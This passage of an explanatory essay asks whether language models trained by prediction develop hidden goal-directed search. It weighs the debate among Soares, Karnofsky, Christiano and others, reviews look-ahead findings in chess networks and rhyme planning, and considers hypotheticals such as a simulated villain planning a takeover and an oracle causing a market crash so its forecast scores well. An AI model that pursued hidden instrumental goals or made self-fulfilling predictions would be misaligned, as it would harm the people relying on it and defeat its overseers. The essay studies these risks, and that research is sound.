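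Byrnes's argument about frozen weights doesn't apply to this kind of retraining. He separately doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. But the group wouldn't have to be closed, because scientists could test the models' ideas in experiments and train the next model on those that worked. Each model would still learn by prediction, but scientists would use the experimental results to select its training data, so the process as a whole would search for ideas that succeed.

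## Does predicting a good researcher require goal-directed search?

Predicting a good researcher probably requires some goal-directed reasoning, because researchers reason that way when they get stuck. But nobody has shown that this reasoning must be a search hidden inside the network. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if imitation ever produces new science, which Byrnes doubts, the network will contain something that reasons towards goals.

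### What words leave out

In item 32 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to destroy humanity, Yudkowsky argues that words only trace people's real thoughts and that no dataset can contain the underlying thinking. He concludes that training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible, unless the system is "powerful enough to contain inner intelligences figuring out the humans". He adds that such a system would no longer really work by imitating human thought.

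A published proof, for example, may open by defining an odd-looking function that makes the terms cancel forty lines later. The mathematician may have tried dozens of other functions first, but none of them appear in the paper. A network that has to predict the definition from the theorem gets no record of how she found it.

In symbols, let $x$ be the text so far, $w$ the next words and $h$ a line of thought that the author might have had. Then

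$$P(w\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(w\mid h,x)$$

A perfect predictor's probabilities therefore match those of someone who considered every line of thought that could have produced the text. In this sense, Yudkowsky is clearly right. But the equation doesn't specify how a network computes the left-hand side. The network might work through the possible thoughts, or it might have learned the answer directly from many similar texts.

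Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calling item 32 fairly plausible but not at all obvious. He wrote that even if language reflects thought only very shallowly, AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting people, because the feedback comes so quickly. A network that predicts a scientist's notebook is corrected after every token, while one trained only on results might get one correction after months of work.

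Christiano also pointed out that developers can choose methods between copying each step of reasoning and rewarding only the final outcome. For instance, they might train a model on experts' judgments of each stage of a project. Soares sees a drawback in moving away from the individual steps, because the more coarsely a system imitates people, the more freedom it has to reach a human-looking result by alien methods, and the more its training resembles rewarding outcomes.

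### A researcher called Alice

Soares has a more specific account of what the hidden thinking would involve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, summarised his long exchange of messages with Soares in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Karnofsky partly disagrees with Soares, but Soares reviewed the text and broadly endorsed its description of his views.

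Both men already believed that outcome-based training for ambitious, creative work would push AI systems towards convergent instrumental subgoals. Karnofsky therefore proposed a hypothetical training process that seemed much safer. Developers train a network with about 1,000 times as many weights as GPT-3 to predict text. Karnofsky assumes that the network could then replace today's best alignment researchers and solve most of the alignment problem by itself. The developers then use a little reinforcement learning, perhaps ten training episodes, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would. This training rewards the network for resembling her rather than for making discoveries, but the network has to keep resembling her even when it works with questions and insights unlike any in its training data.

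Alice is a researcher who studies what the individual neurons in a network do. Early in training, a model trained to predict her learns shallow facts, such as her favourite colour, or that she starts on another neuron when she finishes examining one. Once there are no more of these to learn, it can improve only by predicting what Alice does after she has decoded many neurons and needs to redesign her whole method, or after she has decoded all of them and has to work out how they fit together.

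Soares thinks the network must then either acquire the habits that get Alice through such moments or produce text that sounds like Alice but makes no progress. Those habits are reflecting on her goal, removing obstacles, and improving her position by gaining general understanding, resources or options. Without them, the network might decode the first neuron again, pick a neuron from some unrelated network, or write at length about what Alice has already done.

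The network could learn these habits from ordinary text rather than from Alice's own writing. Ordinary text contains many examples because people remove obstacles and keep their options open in almost everything they do. Karnofsky and Soares also agree that it is more plausible that training would strengthen a habit if the habit is small. Keeping track of the scarcest resource might be one such habit. If enough small habits add up to goal-directed behaviour, a network could acquire that behaviour gradually.

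Karnofsky admits that the scenario seems unrealistic for the training that was common in 2023, but he finds it just as unrealistic that a network would learn to do frontier research from next-token prediction at all. If it did, he reasons, the text must have contained places where the network could improve its predictions only by working out a real research step. As the earlier loss calculation showed, such places may contribute very little to the average loss, so a network could improve for a long time without learning to handle them.

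The part of Soares's argument that concerns research has three premises:

1. Open-ended research keeps reaching points where no plan says what to do next, and researchers get past them with goal-directed moves.
2. A network can predict what a researcher does at those points only by making such moves itself.
3. A cruder imitation, which fails at those points, would be no use for new research.

If all three are true, any predictor that does useful new research reasons towards goals. To conclude that such a predictor would be dangerous, Soares must also assume that the network learns these habits well before it learns Alice's restraint.

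### Premise 1: research depends on goal-directed moves

John Wentworth, another AI-safety researcher, gave an example in a comment on Karnofsky's write-up. He had spent several weeks trying to show that a certain probability distribution had to take a specific form, and became convinced that it didn't. A researcher in this position asks why he wanted the result. Perhaps the form had useful properties. He then looks for another way to get what he wanted, such as a more general form with a weaker version of those properties.

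Wentworth says that researchers do this within minutes when a promising idea fails, and over months or years when a whole approach fails. He guesses that engineers have had the same experience. But doing this matters only when nobody has a correct plan from the start.

Soares thinks that good research needs this kind of reflection at every level, including the highest. A scientist who asks "What am I trying to do, and why?" may come away with a better experiment, or may realise that she no longer cares about the question. Soares finds it hard to separate these two outcomes. He has in mind a system that develops new concepts and ways of thinking, as people do when they do research, not one that rewrites its own code. He adds that most societies capable of so much radically new reasoning also go through large cultural changes.

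Soares thinks the slowest part of intellectual progress is noticing that a model of the world is wrong and letting it go. Wentworth agrees that this is necessary, but he thinks the slowest part, at least for competent researchers, is finding pieces of a correct model among exponentially many possibilities. If a cell has 30 components and each may or may not matter for a disease, there are $2^{30}$ combinations to consider, more than a billion.

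If Wentworth is right, research depends less on reflection about goals but just as much on search. A search for the components that matter in a disease could be as narrow as a chess program's search through moves. Such a search would make the system an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even if the system had no interest in money, influence or its own survival.

Karnofsky can even imagine a system that is "dumb in many ways and not particularly reflective" and still does alignment research of almost any quality. He says this may be the more important of his disagreements with Soares, because a system that had to reflect a great deal would face situations very unlike its training, where he too would trust it much less. He bases his view on his sense of how creative work happens and on conversations with machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, who he believes understood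 Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he is very unsure of this reading of them. He doesn't describe how an unreflective system would get past the points where Alice gets stuck, so his doubt is mostly a competing intuition.

A later reviewer of Karnofsky's post, writing after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, also called this a battle of intuitions but leaned towards Soares. The reviewer argued that even purely mental work involves planning how to think about a problem, carrying out the plan and reconsidering one's methods. The reviewer's own work on alignment had also prompted a good deal of reflection about values. Alignment may be unusual in this respect, since it is partly about what people should want. A chemist whose catalyst fails can ask what she needed it for and try another without reconsidering her values.

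The premise therefore seems right about open-ended research, at least if the moves can be as modest as the chemist's, but it doesn't cover all valuable research. Soares grants that a "shallow" imitator could learn to analyse 1,000 neurons the way a team at Anthropic had analysed 10. One commenter suggested that greatly scaling up such routine work would help human researchers form new insights, which the model could then apply. People would only need to take the steps for which there is no plan.

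### Premise 2: predicting these moves means making them

A satnav finds its route by searching, but predicting its directions doesn't always require a search. A commuter who has made the same journey a hundred times remembers the next instruction. A visitor can often guess it, because routes tend to join the nearest main road and stay on it. A passenger who can see the screen while the satnav compares three routes only has to notice which is fastest. But if a bridge on the route closes overnight and the screen is off, the commuter's memory is useless and the visitor's guess is unreliable, so predicting the directions requires finding a route on a map.

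Soares's argument is about unfamiliar situations, such as the commuter finding the bridge closed. In familiar ones, a network can rely on stored patterns, as the commuter does on an ordinary morning. But the network may also have been trained on thousands of accounts of scientists getting unstuck by trying a simpler case, checking an instrument or asking a colleague in another field, so Alice may be dealing with a new problem in a familiar way. Soares expects this reply. He says that where pattern-matching does help in such situations, the most useful patterns will be those in which somebody stepped back to see the whole problem, gained options or removed an obstacle.

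This makes Soares's argument harder to rebut but weakens its conclusion. A network that has learned "when an approach fails, ask what it was for" has a goal-directed habit. That habit need not involve internal search, so it doesn't by itself make the network an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Karnofsky writes that a system can be dangerous without maximising any simple measure of success. So Soares could be right that a predictor of Alice must have her habits, even if the predictor never searches internally.

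Learned shortcuts are like the visitor's guess. Suppose that Alice considers 10 options at each of six steps before choosing a plan, which gives a million possible sequences. A network with 100 layers can do many calculations in parallel within each layer, but it probably can't examine a million plans in one forward pass. If it predicts her choice in one pass, it has probably learned which plans tend to look promising, and perhaps searches a little among the best few. The fixed number of layers is therefore evidence against a long hidden search, but not against a short one. The shortcut may fail on a really new problem, where past plans are a poor guide.

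The remaining possibility is that the search takes place in the text, as it did with the riddle about the coffee bean. If the model writes Alice's notebook instead of her finished paper, each prediction only has to supply a small step. The whole process is still a goal-directed search, but most of it is written out in the notebook.

Item 32 applies here too, because a notebook also leaves things out. Alice writes down the idea she tried, but not why it came to her before a thousand others. If the hard part is mostly having the right idea, the network has to find that idea within its layers, and the written search only refines it. But if the hard part is mostly testing many ordinary ideas patiently, the network can do nearly all of the work in the text. Soares and Wentworth disagree about roughly this question, and the answer probably differs between sciences.

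Christiano partly supports Yudkowsky on this premise. He agrees that a network imitating records of somebody trying to be nice is more likely to eventually learn the physical process that produced the records than a general habit of niceness. By the same reasoning, a network that keeps improving at predicting Alice should come to represent how she thinks. But representing how someone searches is different from running the full search. For example, a biographer may know exactly how a chess champion chooses moves and still be unable to find those moves.

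Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed when a network would change from one to the other. Yudkowsky said that people can certainly train powerful systems on imitation, and that in the limit they will get an optimizer that works out how to imitate humans. Christiano replied that the question was when a misaligned optimizer would appear relative to superhuman behaviour. He added that a network might plan how best to predict Alice, or it might produce plans only because it is predicting a text in which Alice makes them. He thought that the language models of 2022 clearly worked in the second way, because it was much easier to get a plan out of them by having them imitate a planner than by giving them a text that they could predict only by solving a hard problem.

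### Premise 3: a cruder imitation would be useless

Suppose that a project takes Alice 1,000 steps and that at 10 of them no plan says what to do. A model that predicts all the other steps and none of these 10 is right 99% of the time, and it never finishes the project. If it had an even chance of making a good move at each of the 10 points, it would get through all of them about once in a thousand attempts:

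$$0.5^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}\approx 0.1\%$$

This fairly illustrates why Soares expects a mediocre imitator to wander. But if something outside the model could recognise a good move and immediately check the model's move at each difficult point, the model would need two tries per point on average, or about 20 in total. This external search makes up for what the imitator lacks without making the imitator itself any more goal-directed.

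So it matters a great deal how easy good research moves are to recognise. Christiano thinks that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky takes the opposite view of the outputs that would matter most, arguing that a plan from a more capable AI will depend on facts about the world that people don't know, so they can't work out all its effects. Alice's difficult moments lie somewhere between these cases. A proof checker can approve a proof in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether she was right to redesign her method.

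Yudkowsky had used a similar dilemma in an earlier post, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano had suggested building a powerful system out of many AI imitations of a person, each doing a small part of the work. According to a reader called Eli, one of Yudkowsky's objections was that copying a human exactly is so demanding that very exact imitations would need enormous computing power and would already have to be superintelligent, while inexact ones might not be very intelligent. Christiano agreed that the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were legitimate, but he didn't accept the post's account of Christiano's own views.

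The later reviewer of Karnofsky's post thought a simulation of a researcher may be "too good to be safe" or "too bad to be useful", and wasn't sure that anything lies between. The reviewer was worried partly because Karnofsky seems to rely on the simulation being poor. He might expect an imitator not to build tiny robots to take over the world, because the alignment researchers in its training data never do. But the reviewer could imagine circumstances in which doing so would be right. A sufficiently good simulation of the reviewer would do it in those circumstances, and might misjudge whether they had arisen.

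The three writers place the danger at different levels of accuracy:

| What the model gets right about Alice | Soares | Karnofsky | Later reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her routine steps only | Useless for new research | Excellent research may need little reflection | Probably too poor to be useful |
| Her moves when stuck, but not all her values | Dangerous | Possibly safe, since avoiding obvious harm may be easy to learn | Dangerous, though the case isn't conclusive |
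| Everything | Safe | Safe | Not necessarily safe, since many people would abuse great power |

Soares thinks a perfect copy of Alice would be safe, but that training produces something dangerous long before it produces a perfect copy. The reviewer doubts that even the perfect copy would be safe. This makes the reviewer's dilemma harder to escape than Soares's, but it depends on the copy having far more power than Alice ever had. A copy of an ordinary scientist that can only write text for other scientists to read doesn't have that kind of power.

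A model's accuracy probably varies with what it is predicting, but all versions of the dilemma also treat accuracy as a single quantity. On BrainBench, fairly small models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than neuroscientists did, though they were not accurate copies of a neuroscientist. A model could likewise be excellent at predicting Alice's technical decisions and poor at predicting her everyday choices or how she would behave with unlimited power. A usable range is more likely to exist if research ability can develop separately like this. Soares would reply that the most important technical decisions draw on her general habits of pursuing goals, so the disagreement still depends on how much research relies on those habits.

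### How confident each side is

Soares is about 85% confident in his overall view of this kind of training. Since the view requires both the claim about research and the claim about restraint, he must be at least 85% confident in each. His general pessimism about AI doesn't depend on this view, because he thinks things could also go wrong in several other ways. Karnofsky thinks someone who studied the matter in much more detail than he has might reasonably reach about 70%. The exchange made Karnofsky take the problem more seriously, but he still considers it much less likely than Soares does.

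Soares says his confidence comes from playing a sort of game against himself. One player describes a way the trained system might go wrong, and the other names a situation in the training data that would already have corrected it. The first player then has to find a subtler failure, and so on, until one of them must resort to something far-fetched. Soares believes he would win, but he concedes that the cases are all made up and that it is hard to agree on whose are more far-fetched. A commenter who played both sides ended up slightly closer to Karnofsky's view, but suspected that more expert players might have reached a different result.

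In 2022, Christiano thought there might be a 50-50 chance that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world. He cited the previous five years of progress in language models as significant evidence. His estimate contradicts Yudkowsky's view that training a powerful system entirely on human words is probably impossible, but it doesn't directly contradict Soares's estimate, because a method can be competitive whether or not the network searches internally. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to their models, and the later reviewer wondered whether the small amount in Karnofsky's thought experiment could ever have been enough.

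## Have networks trained by prediction been found to search internally?

Researchers have found networks that work out future moves or words before choosing the next one, but they haven't yet shown a network running a complete, reliable internal search. The best evidence comes from a chess network that learned to predict the results of another program's search. Some language models choose rhymes in advance, though studies disagree about how common this is. Next-token training can fail to teach planning, even on a puzzle that a person could solve by tracing a line backwards.

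### How to tell search from a good guess

A network searches internally if it generates candidates, evaluates them and uses the evaluations to select one. A network that represents its next few moves along one line of play is looking ahead, but it is searching only if it also compares that line with others.

A network could find a good chess move without doing either. For example, it could have learned that a knight attacking the king and queen at once usually wins material. So researchers have to study its activations as well as its play.

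One way to look for internal search is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a future move from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have computed much of the answer itself, so researchers run the same test on a network with random weights. The other method is to change some activations and see whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, separates the two kinds of evidence. Part of a network has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better from there than from elsewhere. It is "causally active" only if swapping in activations from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme.

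The size of the problem rules out some kinds of search. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so if each side moves three times, the number of possible lines is

$$30^6=729{,}000{,}000$$

A network with 270 million weights that receives the position as 79 tokens does roughly 21 billion multiplications in one forward pass. That is about 29 multiplications for each line, far too few to update the board six times and evaluate the resulting position.

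Chess engines avoid examining every line by using a standard method called alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that earlier results have shown to be pointless. If it tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 54,000 of the 729 million lines. But each decision to skip a move depends on earlier results, and a network with 16 layers can perform only a few such steps in sequence. A search within one forward pass would therefore have to be very selective, using learned patterns to pick out the few lines worth following.

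### Grandmaster-level chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of a search program's skill a network can learn by prediction. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. They trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move.

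The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network can't have solved most of them from memory.

Software ran the network once for every legal move and played the move with the highest predicted value, which amounts to an external search one move deep. When the network predicted an almost certain win for all of the top five moves, the software also used Stockfish. Without Stockfish, the network sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game.

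Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, which is pure imitation. With 9 million weights, this kind of network solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one trained to predict values. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides one preferred move but about 30 values.

Adding a real search still makes a chess program much stronger. In a tournament between programs, the largest network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 2292 when its network chose moves alone and 2858 with 400 search simulations.

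These ratings don't show how the networks choose their moves. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed, puzzle accuracy rose unevenly from 55% with two layers to 81% with 16, then fell slightly with 32. More layers would help a network that looks ahead step by step, but they would also help one that recognises complicated patterns.

Unfamiliar positions are a better test of search, because a program that searches by applying the rules doesn't need to have seen similar positions before. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a pure imitator with 270 million weights on Stockfish's preferred moves. They tested it on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Over 99% of its moves were legal, but its rating fell from 115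 points above a weakened version of Stockfish in standard chess to 124 points below it in Chess960. Against opponents on Lichess, its ratings in the two variants were almost equal, perhaps because people also rely on memorised openings.

The network did worse at Horde, in which one side has 36 pawns and no king, and the other side wins by capturing all the pawns. It finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants, although it won 76 of its 250 games on the capturing side.

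These results suggest that the network learned the rules well but evaluates positions using patterns specific to ordinary chess. They don't rule out internal search, because a network that searched would still have to evaluate the positions it reached, and in Horde its evaluations would often be wrong.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

Leela's network has provided most of the direct evidence. It learned from games Leela played against itself, whereas Zhang and colleagues' chess networks learned from human games. Leela chooses its moves in these games by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and visits the promising ones most often. The network is trained to predict what share of these visits each move received, so it learns by predicting the results of a search.

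In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and switched off the external search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

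The network has separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on the square where the third move would land with activations from a slightly altered position. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the first move's destination and the square that was changed in the altered position.

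One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers controlling such transfers. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single one to zero had an effect that would cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

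This is strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, which suggests that it compares where the two lines lead. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though the signs for the seventh were faint.

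Different parts of the network were active depending on whether successive moves landed on the same square and whether the line ended in checkmate. The network may therefore have learned several specialised methods instead of one general way to search. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) examines a newer Leela network. It identifies the internal features that most influenced each of the network's two preferred moves, such as one that detects an opposing knight. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to assess its candidates largely in parallel. Some of this separation comes from the network's design, which calculates each move's score only from the squares where the move starts and ends.

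The assessments weren't always reliable. In one position, White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 92%. A program that searched even one move deep would have found the checkmate in both positions.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles that the network had apparently solved before giving a wrong answer. They calculated which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer, and in these puzzles an earlier layer favoured the correct move. The network was still looking ahead, since a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy here, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved.

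In these puzzles, the correct move was usually a sacrifice, but the network's late layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to make the network less cautious, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training target didn't cause these errors, because when they ran Leela's search on the same positions, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average.

So the network can have a good candidate move and information about where it leads, yet select a different move. This doesn't fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer very well, because an optimizer selects the option that scores best on its internal objective. One could still call the network an optimizer if its objective favors safe moves, but nobody has identified such an objective inside it.

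### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Evidence from language models is more relevant to research, but there is less of it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, identified words that could rhyme at the end of a line of verse before it started writing the line. These words influenced how it wrote the whole line. The study doesn't show that prediction alone produced this ability, because commercial models go through further training.

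Suppose a couplet begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A model that improvises would continue with any suitable words and look for a rhyme only near the end of the second line, while a model that plans might choose "night" first and then mention the dawn to lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it represents a future word or idea that it goes on to produce, and this representation changes the words before it. For example, a model that had planned to write "accountant" wrote "an" before it instead of "a". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights and found that larger models planned better. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

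Other studies disagree about smaller models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models, the smallest with 1 billion weights. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that improvising was enough for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, to do the task Lindsey and colleagues had given Claude. The studies used different methods, and a search for individual planning features could miss a plan spread across many features.

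*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* also compared the base version of Gemma with an instruction-trained version on short programming problems. Among the problems that the instruction-trained version solved, the base model reliably solved those that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. Instruction training may have improved planning, but the planning problems may also be harder, and the comparison leaves out problems that the instruction-trained version failed.

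Choosing a rhyme also needs much less search than choosing an experiment. A model can retrieve several words that rhyme with "fright" without computing what would follow from each.

### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a task in which networks don't learn to look ahead even though every example requires it. The network gets a star-shaped map, in which several chains of numbered points lead out from the centre. The input lists the links between points in random order and names the end of one chain, and the network has to write out the path from the centre to that end. A person could solve this by starting at the end and following the links back.

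Only the first step is difficult. With five arms, a network that can't look ahead has a one-in-five chance of choosing the right one. After that, each point has only one link leading outwards, so the network can find the next point by looking it up in the list.

Under teacher forcing, the network is trained to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. After the first step, those tokens reveal the right arm, so the network learns to look up links, which gives it most of the path without planning. To predict the first step, it would have to learn to trace the whole arm back from its end, with no partial credit for learning part of the trace. Networks trained this way chose the first step no better than chance. They learned the task when the training paths ran from the end to the centre, because every step was then a simple lookup.

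The proof described earlier, which opens by defining an odd-looking function, may present the same problem. A network could learn to predict the forty lines after the definition without learning to predict the definition itself. This weakens the claim that better prediction must lead to hidden planning, but it also supports Soares's point that a cruder imitation would fail where research is hardest.

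Networks sometimes succeed at such tasks. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work that found an understandable reasoning algorithm inside a small transformer trained to find paths through trees.

Some of the problem may come from predicting one token at a time. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed simple tasks that loosely resemble creative work. Some required finding new connections in a network of facts, as research and analogies do, and others required constructing new patterns, as protein design does. The researchers found that, on these tasks, next-token training was short-sighted and led to too much memorisation.

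Two alternatives produced more varied and original results. In teacherless training, the network predicts several future tokens without seeing the correct ones in between. A diffusion model generates a whole passage by gradually refining it. Both methods can learn from recorded examples without any reward for success, so they still count as imitation.

### Training on searches written out as text

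Developers can also put searches into the training data. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 32, a player might try 6 × 7 = 42, then subtract 4 and 2 to get 36. The player could then go back and try 4 × 7 = 28, then add 6 and subtract 2 to get 32.

Gandhi and colleagues used simple search programs to produce written records of such attempts, including the mistakes, and trained a language model from scratch to predict them. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57% of the 500,000 records reached a correct answer. The model was still 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best solutions. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since a model that writes out several attempts uses more forward passes.

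Long searches don't fit in a model's context window. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Gandhi and colleagues therefore used rules of thumb to keep the searches short, which made the searches less successful.

This kind of search takes place in the text, not inside the network. It resembles Algorithm Distillation, in which a transformer trained to predict records of improvement learned to improve at tasks itself. In both cases, the network learned a process because its training data showed it, but published research rarely shows the process behind its results.

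### From board games to research

No study has shown that a network can play strong chess using shortcuts alone. Ruoss and colleagues' network might also look ahead, since Jenner and colleagues note that it is similar to Leela's in design and strength. But because chess has so many possible lines, any such network must get most of its skill from learned judgments about which moves are worth considering. Looking ahead can then improve the choice between a few of them.

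Training on prediction sometimes produces look-ahead, and the form of the training data may help explain when. Leela's network has to predict the best move without seeing what follows, so every training example is like the difficult first step in the star puzzle. In ordinary text, most tokens come after the author has made the important choices, and the network can often predict them from the preceding text. Next-token training on text should therefore encourage planning less consistently than Leela's training.

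The chess results are also hard to extend to research because scientists have nothing like Stockfish that could score billions of possible next steps in a project. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong program to label the data and is unlikely to produce a network much better than that program. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which learned from general text and then from instruction training, may be a better comparison for research. In their tests, it solved 66.5% of the puzzles, far fewer than the networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations. The look-ahead found so far is also short, about seven moves in chess or one line of a poem, while a research plan may cover months of work. But a model can write down most of such a plan, so the look-ahead inside the network might not need to be any longer.

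Sandmann and colleagues ask whether late layers might also override correct solutions in mathematical reasoning, but they leave the question open. If late layers do this, a model trained on human text could work out an unusual idea and then replace it with a more conventional one.

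## Would search inside a predictor pursue aims of its own?

Search inside a predictor trained only on recorded text probably wouldn't have aims beyond the prediction it helps to make. If people or software act on the predicted text step by step, the resulting process could still pursue aims.

If a predictor does contain real search, although nobody has yet found a complete example, a goal could belong to any of three things: the simulated author, the predictor as a whole, or a subroutine, meaning some part of the network that does one job. For example, when a predictor writes the notebook of an invented chemist who wants a Nobel Prize, the chemist wants the prize, the predictor might aim at accurate predictions, and a subroutine that picks which reactions to consider next might have an aim that matches neither. An argument that rules out a worrying goal in one of them may not apply to the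 others.

### The simulated author's aims

janus's essay *Simulators* (2022) separates the predictor from the characters it writes. In janus's comparison, the laws of physics govern everything a person does while taking a test, but physics isn't trying to pass. A predictor similarly determines how the chemist's notebook continues without wanting her prize. janus adds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, up to the limit of the model's own ability. The same weights can write for the chemist in one window and for her rival in another.

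Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress also separates the predictor from the character it predicts, but it is less comforting. An actress who plays a murderer doesn't want to kill anyone, and one who plays a saint needn't be kind. If the predictor did have aims, we couldn't learn them from the notebook. An actress, unlike physics, also has a life outside the play. Neither comparison is evidence about whether a real network is more like an actress or more like physics.

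Developers already rely on something like janus's picture when they train a model to stay in a helpful character. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that "helpful" and "harmless" seem easy to select, but calls the underlying theory an incomplete account of how AI systems behave.

A simulated author can be dangerous even if the network has no aims. Cohen and Hutter discuss this possibility as the "Character Destiny Argument", which they take from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator starts to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story until the AI takes over the world. They reply that this is unlikely to happen by accident, because "people on Earth wrote this" explains the text better. A user could set it up on purpose, but the imitator would then write what a human novelist would write, and a human novelist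 can't produce a plan that would actually conquer the world, even if the imitator's output were connected to the internet.

This reply works well for an imitator of ordinary people, but less well for the system that Sutskever proposed. If a prompt describing a superhuman mathematician can produce a proof that no person could find, a prompt describing a superhuman villain might produce a plan that no person could find. The reply depends on the model planning no better than a human author, and a developer who wants superhuman research is trying to remove that limit.

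Cohen and Hutter's main argument for safety has a similar weakness. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that did both would therefore be easy to tell from any person, which would make it a terrible imitation. This is a good reason to demand careful arguments from anyone who predicts disaster. But the argument compares the AI with what humans do, and that standard becomes unclear once the AI is prompted to imitate someone who has never existed.

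### A predictor that prefers predictable outcomes

The most obvious goal to attribute to the predictor itself is accuracy. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains why even this goal could be dangerous in an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If its developers score it on how its predictions turn out, it has an incentive to give answers that make events more predictable, and it might even make a self-fulfilling prophecy.

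For instance, suppose traders trust an oracle completely. If it publishes a forecast of a crash, they sell, and the market crashes 95% of the time. If it publishes a forecast of calm, the market stays calm 70% of the time. With calibrated probabilities, the oracle's average loss is about 0.29 bits when it forecasts a crash and 0.88 bits when it forecasts calm, so it scores better by causing a crash.

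A base model doesn't face this incentive in training. Let $q$ be the model's prediction and $p$ the distribution of what really happens. An oracle scored on the future and a model trained on an archive have different losses:

$$\text{future: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_q}[-\log q(y)]\qquad\qquad \text{archive: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)]$$

On the left, the outcome depends on the prediction, as the subscript shows. On the right, somebody wrote the next word years ago and no prediction can change it, so the model can lower its loss only by matching the text.

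Developers could accidentally bring the incentive back. If they released several forecasting models and kept whichever had the best record, they would favour one that had nudged events towards its own forecasts. A model could also acquire a general aim of being right that training never specifically rewarded, and act on it once its predictions had effects. The loss alone would not be enough for this, though. Some part of the network would also have to represent how its predictions affect the world, and Cohen and Hutter doubt that any part would.

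### Choosing what to think about

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky disagreed with people who thought an oracle wouldn't need goals. He wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what information to gather and which strategies to try. He argued that we overlook such goals in ourselves. When a friend asks the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel that you are pursuing a goal, but you wanted to answer, turned your head to look, and at some point bought a watch.

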